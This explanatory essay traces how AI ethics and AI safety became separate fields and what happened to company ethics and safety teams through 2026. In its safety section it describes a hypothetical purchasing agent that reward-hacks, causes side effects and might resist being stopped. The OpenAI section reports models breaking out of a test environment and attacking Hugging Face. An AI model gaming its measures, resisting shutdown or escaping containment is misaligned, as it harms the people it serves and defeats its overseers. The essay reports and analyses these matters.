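# The AI ethics industry and the funding of AI safety research

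## How AI ethics and AI safety became separate fields

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and practice that deal with the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI ethics covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that no one is accountable for. AI safety is research on how to keep highly capable AI systems from acting against human intentions or causing catastrophe, and how to keep people from misusing them.

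AI ethics and AI safety have both become paid occupations. Since the mid-2010s, companies, consultancies, universities and foundations have built an AI ethics industry of company teams, auditors, certifiers and sponsored research programmes. AI safety grew alongside it with funding from a small group of donors, AI companies and governments. The two fields share some technical problems, and in their early years their researchers spoke at the same conferences. But they started from different concerns, and neither concern prompted the oldest academic work on ethics and AI.

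### Machine ethics

That older work was about the behavior of machines themselves. Researchers called it machine ethics, and *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) dates its beginnings to the early 2000s. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) uses a driverless train as its example. If the train's software knows that five railway workers are on one track and a child is on the other, do we want it to take that into account when it steers?

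They argued from engineering practice that machines should have some moral capacity. Hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, work on the parts of a modern system, so nobody can fully foresee how the whole will act in a new situation. Careful designers are therefore not enough, and the machine needs its own means of judging its options. They left open whether such a machine would really be a moral agent, but argued that it had to act as if it were one.

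In *Machine Ethics*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson drew the same boundary, between ethics for machines and ethics for the people who use them. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* divided the methods of machine ethics into top-down systems, where a programmer writes in an ethical theory; bottom-up systems, which acquire their behaviour through machine learning or artificial evolution; and hybrids. The reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* noted that Wallach and Allen admitted it was early to start discussing artificial moral agents.

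The early experiments were tiny. In one, the Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen studied one kind of medical dilemma, in which a patient turns down treatment. Their way of scoring the duties involved allowed only 18 possible cases. They trained a program on four of these, and it learned a rule for when a health worker should challenge the patient's decision. The rule gave the answer ethicists agreed on in the other 14.

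The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported this project with $110,631 for 2005 and 2006. In NSF's award abstract, *SGER* (2005), the investigators wrote that the issue "has seen little serious scientific effort". Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a later NSF award of $76,243 over nearly four years to the same university, Hartford. In 2014 the US Navy announced a five-year grant of $7.5 million, about forty times the two Hartford awards together. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the grant was going to Tufts, Brown, Yale, Georgetown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. According to Brown University's *Can a machine have morals?* (2014), the aim was to give robots "moral competence", and Brown's share of the work began with a model of moral competence in humans.

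One plausible reason the field stayed small for so long is that few manufacturers had a product that needed the research, so presumably few had a reason to pay for it. This is an inference from the NSF abstract, which says that until shortly before it was written, a machine's actions either had negligible ethical impact, like a calculator's, or took place under a human operator, like those of a robot on a car assembly line.

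The field's founders did not fear catastrophe either. Allen and colleagues wrote that advanced robots would neither enslave nor exterminate humanity, and they expected the benefits of autonomous machines to outweigh the drawbacks. They did expect more ordinary harms, such as a search engine that gathers private data or an automated medical system that refuses someone an operation. They looked for the remedy in the machine itself, while the people who built AI ethics a decade later looked for it in training data, companies and law.

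### Deployed systems, principles and conferences

By the mid-2010s, software was already helping to decide whom to hire, who got a loan and how long someone spent in prison, as *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) pointed out. Researchers could test such software without a theory of machine morality, by counting its mistakes and seeing whom they affected.

*Gender Shades* shows how. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were a poor instrument, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled each person's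 skin type on a six-point medical scale. Taken as a whole the products looked respectable, with 87.9% to 93.7% of faces right. The errors were very unevenly spread:

| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

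Differences in photo quality could have explained the pattern, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African members alone, whose portraits were of good quality and whose skin types varied most. The pattern held, and Microsoft's product mislabelled only darker-skinned women. They allowed that the cause might be facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that went with skin colour and were rare in the training data. Kennedy, in *Social worlds analysis of AI ethics*, describes the paper as proof that facial recognition is biased, as people often do, but Buolamwini and Gebru tested only the labelling of gender and left the identification of individuals to later work.

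In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products and found that overall error had dropped by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points at the three companies named in the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively. Two companies are a small control group, but the contrast suggests that public embarrassment led the other three to improve their products.

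As these measurements appeared, many organizations also published ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents, 88% of which dated from after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; the rest came from universities, international bodies, professional associations and others. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third. No African or South American country had issued one of its own.

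The 84 documents named many of the same principles, but their issuers could mean quite different things by them. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. For some issuers transparency meant publishing source code, while for others it meant disclosing how a system used data or what its limitations were. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while technical solutions came mostly from companies.

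Jobin and colleagues noted the suspicion that companies were using ethics guidelines to avoid regulation. Critics call this ethics washing, which means presenting ethics work to the public as a substitute for changing conduct or accepting rules. Kennedy goes further and argues that AI ethics began as academic criticism of industry, which industry then took over. Kennedy also says that private actors publish most of the guidelines, but Jobin and colleagues found that companies and private-sector alliances issued 23 of the 84 they counted. That count doesn't refute the argument about industry's power, because a declaration from Google may matter more than several from professional societies.

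The consultancies Accenture and PricewaterhouseCoopers are already on the list, each with a framework for "responsible AI", now companies' usual name for their ethics work. The list also includes OpenAI's charter, a report on malicious uses of AI by researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere, and principles from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its concern with catastrophic risk. In 2019 it was still natural to group all of these together.

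Two conferences for the new work first met in February 2018. One was the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, then called FAT*, which met at New York University's law school and included *Gender Shades* in its proceedings. Its organisers announced that they expected over 450 people and that the programme of 17 papers had grown out of more than four years of workshops. Funders included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, in 2019 and took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting.

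Three weeks before that first meeting, the ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had opened their own Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. The organisers listed value alignment (getting a system to pursue what people want) together with biased data, regulation and job losses as their concerns. Registration sold out at over 300 people, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). The programme began with a panel on the "advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence" (AIES, 2018). One panellist was Wendell Wallach, who with his co-authors had dismissed robot takeovers as science fiction twelve years earlier. DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit of Google's AI company DeepMind, hosted the reception.

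### The other line: from superintelligence to five engineering problems

People worried about superhuman intelligence had their own literature. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both start from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom argues that such a system could turn out extremely well or catastrophically badly, with little in between, so research on its goals has to come before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence derived from current methods would escape control and cause human extinction.

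The main disagreement is over whether people could correct an AI system after it caused harm. Microsoft could correct its gender classifier after an audit. If a superintelligent system with the wrong goal can prevent its own correction, an audit after release comes too late. That premise gives people a reason to work on systems that do not exist yet, though anyone who rejects it will find the work speculative. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the giving that does the most good, adopted the argument and treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority. Many donors to AI safety come from the movement.

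In 2016 six researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, as first author. The paper turned the philosophical worry into an agenda that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. Its five problems are easiest to see in a hypothetical autonomous agent, more capable than any in use now, that handles all of a manufacturer's purchasing for months without asking anyone.

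- Negative side effects: while it drives prices down, the agent ruins something that nobody told it to protect, such as the only local supplier of a vital part.
- Reward hacking: it finds a way to raise its measured savings without saving anything.
- Scalable oversight: it makes thousands of decisions a day, and its managers have time to check ten.
- Safe exploration: to learn what works it has to try new things, and some trials, such as letting the stock of a vital part run out, do damage in themselves.
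- Distributional shift: a war closes a shipping route, conditions no longer resemble those of its training, and it carries on as confidently as before.

None of these problems requires superintelligence, but Roytburg and Miller tie them to the older fears. They link side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues making paperclips at the expense of everything else, and scalable oversight to the problem of supervising something smarter than its supervisors.

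The two fields also published in different places, so a reader of the FAT* proceedings would rarely have come across safety research. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that a considerable amount of interesting safety research never reached peer-reviewed journals or conferences and circulated as preprints or in blogs and their comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had decided on security grounds not to publish most of its work.

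### What each field would study

An AI ethics researcher studying a program that ranks job applicants would check whether it rejects qualified women or older people more often than others, and whose past decisions it learned from. They would also ask whether a rejected applicant can get an explanation and appeal, who answers for a wrong decision, and whether the employer should use such a program at all. A safety researcher might be interested in the same program as a small case of a badly specified objective, since the employer wanted good employees and the program learned to imitate past hiring decisions.

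With the purchasing agent, the emphasis reverses. Safety researchers would work through the five problems and ask whether staff could still stop the agent if it had reason to resist. Ethics researchers would look at the buyers who lost their jobs, the suppliers with no one to complain to, and the question of who is liable. Roytburg and Miller describe the difference as one between control and justice. In their account, safety researchers tend to trace a failure to the objective someone gave the system, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to the institutions and inequalities around the system.

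Much of the technical work in the two fields still overlaps. Neither a job applicant nor a factory manager can see why an AI system did what it did, and both fields work on this problem, under the name of transparency in AI ethics and interpretability in AI safety. Both also work on human oversight. A recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it and a manager who samples ten orders in a thousand both let decisions through unchecked.

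The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety was never a natural one. As late as 2020, Juric and colleagues defined AI safety as the question of how to make AI safe for humans. They treated AI ethics as one of its three branches and fairness as part of technical safety. Five years later, Roytburg and Miller measured a wide gap in co-authorship between the two fields, and people in them were openly disputing which harms should come first.

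Google and Facebook helped fund the first FAT* conference, and consultancies were offering responsible AI frameworks by 2019, so AI ethics had commercial money almost from the start. The definitions of AI ethics and AI safety do not explain how an industry formed around a field rooted in criticism of companies, who pays for the work in each field, or whether that work deals with harms from hiring programs or from agents that do not exist yet.

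## What happened to ethics and safety teams inside AI companies

Several of the companies that published AI principles in the late 2010s also hired teams to apply them. They have since closed, split or moved many of those teams, and from 2024 OpenAI did the same with teams that worked on catastrophic risk. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from journalists with sources inside the companies. Journalists tend to cover closures and resignations rather than routine reviews, so there is much more information about how the teams ended than about what they did.

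### Ethics teams at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard cases under its AI Principles, such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid volunteers from outside the company who would have met four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their advice (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, 2025). Employees and outsiders objected to Google's choice of members, and the company dissolved the council after nine days.

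Google also had an ethics research group, which Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, had founded and led with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. It covered the environmental impact and financial cost of training them, and the racist and sexist language they could pick up from their data. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said the paper fell below the company's bar for publication, while Gebru called that a smokescreen for stifling criticism (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'*, 2022). Gebru left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents.

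In 2021, Twitter's machine-learning ethics team published a test of the program that cropped photographs on the site. The program favoured women over men and white people over Black people by a few percentage points, and Twitter largely gave up automatic cropping in response. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off about half of its staff a week later, saying it was losing more than $4 million a day. The layoffs included the ethics team, as the journalist Will Knight reported in *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter's 'Ethical AI' Team*. In December, Twitter also dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a body of outside advisers.

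Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023 that a reorganisation in October 2022 had cut the team to about seven, and that Microsoft had then laid off those who remained as part of 10,000 job cuts. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the internal rules. The ethics and society team had helped product designers work out what those rules meant for particular products. Microsoft said it had been adding people to the Office of Responsible AI and to its product teams for six years.

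Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information, which first reported the breakup, said most members moved to the group building generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Chloé Bakalar, Meta's chief ethicist, seems to have stayed at the company until the summer of 2025, when OpenAI hired her.

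### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. That same month, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down. By December the company had stopped looking for a successor and was replacing the whole division, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. The three groups that took over were Superalignment; Safety Systems, which worked on releasing models safely; and Preparedness, which assessed what harm models could do.

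OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Jan Leike, who led it with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported soon afterwards that it had never received the computing power it was promised. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), also in Fortune, reported one former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) had left. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 a year later, so even a safety staff of constant size would have become a smaller share of the company.

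Gizmodo has reported on the departures from OpenAI that followed. Miles Brundage, who led a group on AGI readiness, left in October 2024. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left a year later. In February 2026 OpenAI closed a third team, Mission Alignment.

Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment apart from its name, though Gizmodo considered it Superalignment's successor. *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Platformer's original report, describes a team of seven whose purpose was to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) quotes OpenAI's own, grander description of the team's purpose, which was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI confirmed to Ropek that it had given all seven members other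 roles. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned five months later.

The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change to staff in a memo obtained by WIRED. Safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who led alignment research and now became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models at a much faster rate and that the time between releases had shrunk. According to the Free Press Journal (2026), the company argued that safety staff needed a more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches. That is plausible, since people who learn of a model only when it is finished can do little to change it.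 But the merger also makes one person responsible for both research and the checks that might delay it. The Next Web counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

Bakalar left OpenAI the same month, less than a year after joining as its AI ethics lead. The company did not announce her departure, which the Financial Times reported in August in *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. A person familiar with the role said that Bakalar had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had not replaced her. She worked on ethical approaches to building models, the way people interact with AI, and machine consciousness. OpenAI explained having no full-time ethicist by saying that ethics does not belong to one owner or team and that several research teams attend to it. Bakalar had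 made a similar point at a conference, saying that no AI developer should have a single person as its moral centre, but she was arguing for more people with that responsibility.

A week later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the report, then added the denial the next day and admitted that The Next Web should have asked the company for comment beforehand. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that separate senior people now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI adds that they all report to Jain. According to the Italian news agency Adnkronos, the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, is staying to work on AI that improves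 itself. The dispute is over whether a team still exists when its members sit in other teams and share a boss. Constantin's original article raised the practical concern that nobody below that boss has the whole picture any more.

These exits look less targeted at safety and ethics staff when compared with the others at OpenAI that year. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) together name eleven senior people who left between April and August 2026. Four had led work on safety, ethics or the company's mission. The other seven had run areas such as sales, operations, the Sora video app and the science programme. One of Axios' sources called the changes an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Four out of eleven is still a lot if safety and ethics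 make up a small part of senior management, but the departures weren't limited to one kind of executive.

### Google's responsibility staff

Google has reorganized its reviewers several times, but no layoffs among them have been reported. In early 2024 it split up a group of about 30 people who reviewed projects against its AI Principles, after the group's founder, Jen Gennai, had left her role leading it. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, 10% of the group stayed in place and 90% moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services. Trust and safety is part of the global affairs division, which also runs lobbying and public policy.

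In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in the company's research division would join Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

Two years later Google moved responsibility staff the other way. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced changes at DeepMind on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Demis Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive. Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen the internal email, reported that DeepMind's responsibility unit of roughly 90 people would move to global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the reorganisation to early September.

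The unit tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users' minds. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises Woo's findings. Staff told managers the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over safety across its products.

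Google's explanation fits the facts in that the former ethics reviewers were already in global affairs. But Pichai had argued in 2024 that such people belong near the models, and Google, in its reported explanation, did not say why that had changed. OpenAI argued for keeping them close to the models in July 2026, a few weeks before Google did the opposite. There is some merit in both keeping these teams close and moving them away, so a company can nearly always find a respectable reason for either. Who a team reports to and whether it has access to unreleased models are better evidence for judging a move than the company's stated reason.

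### What stayed or grew

Microsoft's surviving office grew. In its 2024 transparency report, the company said that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, up from 350 six months earlier. The count included people with other duties, so it cannot be compared directly with the 30 who once worked on the ethics and society team. Still, it is some evidence that Microsoft did not give up on the subject when it laid off that team.

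In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Because the draft covers how models should behave, it would be evidence about the company's staff only if some office could hold back a model that broke it.

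The Financial Times article on Bakalar's departure also reports that AI developers have been hiring more ethicists and philosophers to deal with increasingly powerful and humanlike systems, but it gives no numbers. If this is right, some of the demand has moved from people who measure bias in products to people who think about what a chatbot is and how it should treat its users.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

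Many critics see this history as evidence that companies use ethics staff for show. In MIT Technology Review in December 2019, Karen Hao called Google's nine-day council the most acute example of ethics washing in AI. When Gebru left Google, Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee and prominent critic of the industry, said the company was telling researchers it would not tolerate critical work.

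It is easier to accuse a company of ethics washing than to define the term. Biddle and colleagues found only 20 English-language publications in the Web of Science database that used it by April 2024, and 15 of them defined it. Some definitions depend on intention, such as wanting good publicity or hoping to head off regulation. Others depend on conduct, such as breaking a public commitment. Biddle and colleagues base their definition on conduct because outsiders can observe it, whereas they can't observe intentions. Under this definition, a company is ethics washing when it signals a commitment to ethics and does not act in line with it. A company that makes no ethical claims therefore cannot be guilty of ethics washing, however badly it behaves.

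Definitions based on intention also face what Ryan and colleagues call a Catch-22. A company that writes its own guidelines looks as if it is trying to avoid regulation, one that helps write the regulation looks as if it is trying to control it, and one that waits for the law looks as if it cares only when forced. If every course of action confirms the suspicion, we can't use that suspicion to judge a particular company.

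The legal scholar Elettra Bietti objected to the critics on other grounds in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She accepts that companies misuse ethics, but argues that many critics now equate ethics with the boards, charters and self-regulation schemes that companies set up in its name, and so dismiss moral philosophy too. She calls this ethics bashing. Some who do it treat ethics as a public relations tool, others as a rival to political organising or as ivory-tower talk. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of examining what people ought to do, and thinks critics need it themselves because the complaint that a company has behaved wrongly is a moral argument.

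Bietti's logic is right, and Gebru's case illustrates it. Gebru's paper was ethics research that Google had paid for, and it also criticised technology Google was building. Anyone who dismissed all company ethics work as ethics washing would have had no reason to object when Google tried to keep the paper from appearing under her name. But Bietti's defence applies to ethical inquiry, not to the company departments where it is done, because a company can employ excellent philosophers and ignore them.

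### How to tell a symbolic office from a real one

Biddle and colleagues set out to detect symbolic ethics offices. They call an office symbolic if a company advertises it as promoting ethical values but it does not promote them, even if the people in it are sincere and able. They count decisions about acceptable risk and about what is "safe enough" as ethics, so the test applies to safety teams too.

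They look for power, in a sense they take from a 1971 theory of organisations by Hickson and colleagues. A unit has power if other units depend on what it does. Three conditions are each necessary and together sufficient:

- The unit copes with uncertainty that matters to the organisation, for instance about how a new model will affect its users.
- Others cannot easily do its work.
- It is central, which means that its work connects with that of other units and that the main business would suffer quickly if it stopped.

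The laboratory that approves each batch in a drug factory passes easily, because if it closes, nothing leaves the building.

Biddle and colleagues list questions that a journalist or regulator could ask to find out whether an AI company's office is like that laboratory. Must projects get the office's approval, and has it ever refused? Do other teams obey it? How do its budget and staff compare with those of the research teams? Can staff criticise the company in public? They argue that a company that advertises its ethics office owes honest answers about it, and that failure to give them is some evidence of ethics washing, though not proof.

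An office can pass and still let the public down. It may be too small for the company or give way whenever a deadline is close, or managers may have captured it and use it to cover up misconduct. Biddle and colleagues expect offices with real power to be rare in private firms, since that power takes steady pressure from customers, regulators or people the company needs to keep.

Google's 2019 council fails, as they say, because its members were outside volunteers with no binding authority and no connection to anyone's daily work. Google lost nothing it needed when it dissolved the council. This is a judgement on the council's design, since Google closed it before it could build up a record. Two of the 2026 cases are harder to judge.

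**OpenAI's Preparedness team.** The team dealt with important uncertainty, since its job was to find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe and to design ways to contain it. OpenAI seems to have found the team's experts hard to replace but not the unit itself, because it kept the experts and spread them across other teams.

How central Preparedness was depends on whether a launch had to wait for its verdict. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the Safety Advisory Group, under Sandhini Agarwal, made "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards a model needed. If that was still so in 2026, Preparedness supplied evidence and someone else decided. Agarwal also left in July 2026, so it matters who makes those decisions now. In early August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its next model, Astra, to tighten internal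 security. Someone at the company could therefore still slow a model down, though outside pressure after the attack on Hugging Face may have done as much as any internal office. On this evidence, Preparedness had real influence, but it depended on people above it.

Obsolete also quotes a former employee who could never tell, while working at OpenAI, what the company had promised on safety or whether it had kept the promise, which counts against OpenAI on the questions about monitoring.

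DeepMind's responsibility unit has about 90 people and runs weapons-related tests on Google's models, so a company would struggle to replace its work quickly. Before the move, it also had a way to influence decisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes an internal council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, that reviews the company's research, projects and collaborations. Biddle and colleagues look for this kind of connection with other units.

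The move threatens this connection because people in global affairs may see a model later and know less about how DeepMind built it. They also now belong to the division that argues Google's case to governments. The move matters little if they can still hold back a Gemini release, but if they can only send a report, the unit is closer to the 2019 council, except that its members are paid. Staff freedom to criticize the company publicly is also a concern. In November 2026, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they may say. Two years earlier, current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind had complained in an open letter about confidentiality agreements.

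One weakness of the criteria is that Biddle and colleagues treat the ease with which companies have shut ethics offices as evidence that the offices were not central. This inference works for the drug factory's laboratory, whose closure stops production, but works badly for an office whose job is to slow things down or protect people outside the company. Closing such an office speeds up production, and the harm falls on someone else, perhaps years later. Twitter's team got the company to change how it showed photographs to millions of people, and Musk could still dismiss it in a day. Biddle and colleagues allow that an office without power in their sense might do some good, but they would still call it "merely performative", which is wrong for a team that changed the product. Their other sign of power, a record of decisions that the office altered or blocked, is a better test.

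### Have companies cut ethics teams and spared safety teams?

Some people in AI ethics suspect that companies drop ethics staff and keep safety staff because they find catastrophic risk a more comfortable subject than discrimination. The cases only partly support that suspicion.

| Team or post | Main concern | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics (2022) | Present harms | Laid off |
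| Microsoft, ethics and society (2023) | Present harms | Laid off |
| Meta, Responsible AI (2023) | Present harms | Moved to product and infrastructure teams |
| Google, reviewers of the AI Principles (2024) | Mostly present harms | About 90% moved to trust and safety |
| OpenAI, Superalignment (2024) | Catastrophic risk | Leaders resigned, team dissolved |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (2026) | The company's mission | All seven moved |
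| OpenAI, AI ethics lead (2026) | Ethics of models and their use | Left, no replacement |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (2026) | Catastrophic risk | Moved to other teams; OpenAI denies disbanding it |
| Google DeepMind, responsibility unit (2026) | Both | Moved as a group |

OpenAI also broke up a safety team, Superalignment, after ten months, and the members of its Preparedness team no longer work as one group. But the only teams described here that a company laid off outright worked on present harms.

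However, that difference may be due to timing, so I would not conclude much from it. Twitter and Microsoft made their cuts during mass layoffs that also included thousands of people who did not work on ethics. OpenAI broke up its safety teams while it was growing and short of experienced researchers, so it had good reason to keep them. Three of the nine cases would have to have turned out differently to reverse the pattern, and four of the nine are from one company.

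The best evidence for the suspicion comes from December 2023, when OpenAI replaced a division that dealt with misuse of its products with three groups, two of them mainly concerned with more powerful models. But the third group, Safety Systems, took on the release of current models. Google's 90 people can't be divided into ethics and safety staff, because the same unit tests whether models will help with nerve agents and studies how chatbots affect lonely users.

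Press reports also make poor data for this kind of comparison. Reporters are quick to call a reorganisation a cut. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* described "staff cuts" at Preparedness, although Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Reporters seldom follow staff after they change teams, so a reader cannot tell whether Meta's former Responsible AI staff spent 2024 testing products for bias or helping to ship them faster. Practitioners' own accounts are a better guide to which is more common. Reporters also hear most from people unhappy enough to talk, who are rare on growing teams.

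## What interviews and surveys of practitioners found

People who do responsible AI work inside companies say the work has become better known and more orderly since 2019, but that companies still put product deadlines ahead of it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, reviews 161 studies of these practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025.

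### The 161 studies

Deng and colleagues began with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched four computer science databases for abstracts that combined a word for a method, such as "interview", with a word for a topic, such as "fairness", "ethics", "safety" or "red team" (people who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses). They also looked at the first 300 results of each query in databases from other disciplines, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. They kept only peer-reviewed work with human participants from industry, which excluded papers that only tested a tool.

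Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, and some studies used more than one method. Only three involved researchers questioning people while watching them work, and only two included controlled experiments. The evidence is therefore mostly what practitioners say about their jobs.

The evidence also comes mostly from the West. Deng and colleagues count only nine studies, out of 161, with participants from Asia. They give conflicting figures for studies with American participants, 130 of the 161 in one place and 38% in another.

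Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they review. Microsoft makes Fairlearn, one of the toolkits whose spread they count as progress. Their findings about how companies treat this work are harsh, so the Microsoft connection doesn't seem to have softened them, but the favourable findings warrant a little more caution.

### What has changed since 2019

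In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Privacy was the exception, because European and Californian law had already made it a concern. In later studies, even people outside responsible AI roles could explain why the subject mattered.

Most of this comparison is between different groups of people several years apart, so part of the change may come from who agreed to talk. Emmanuelle Vaast's study is better evidence because the same 26 practitioners were interviewed in 2020 and 2023. They thought the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

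Fairness testing has also become more routine. In the early studies, a developer might find a bias by accident, or start looking only after outsiders reported one. Since 2023, many practitioners have described set procedures, and some teams check their training data for bias while they are still deciding what the system should do. Documentation has become more routine too, and now counts towards some workers' performance targets.

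Publication dates are a rough guide to when these changes happened. Deng and colleagues cite the "David and Goliath" study by Ryan and colleagues as recent evidence that practitioners are adopting a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That study first came out in 2022, but the institute published the framework in 2023. Dozens of studies support the overall trend, but this doubtful citation is a reason not to date it too precisely.

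Toolkits such as Fairlearn, IBM's AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool help developers compare how a model treats different groups. Few practitioners knew such tools before 2022, and many now use and adapt them, though not always well. In a 2022 study by Deng and others, some participants tried to remove sex bias by deleting sex from the data. A hiring program can still infer sex from other details, such as a career break, and without the deleted data nobody can measure how differently the program treats men and women.

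Practitioners can just as easily choose the wrong measure of fairness. A hiring program can invite equal shares of men and women to interview and still reject more of the qualified women than of the qualified men, so it passes one fairness test and fails another. In 2023 Agathe Balayn, who also co-wrote the review, reported that many practitioners ran all the measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair.

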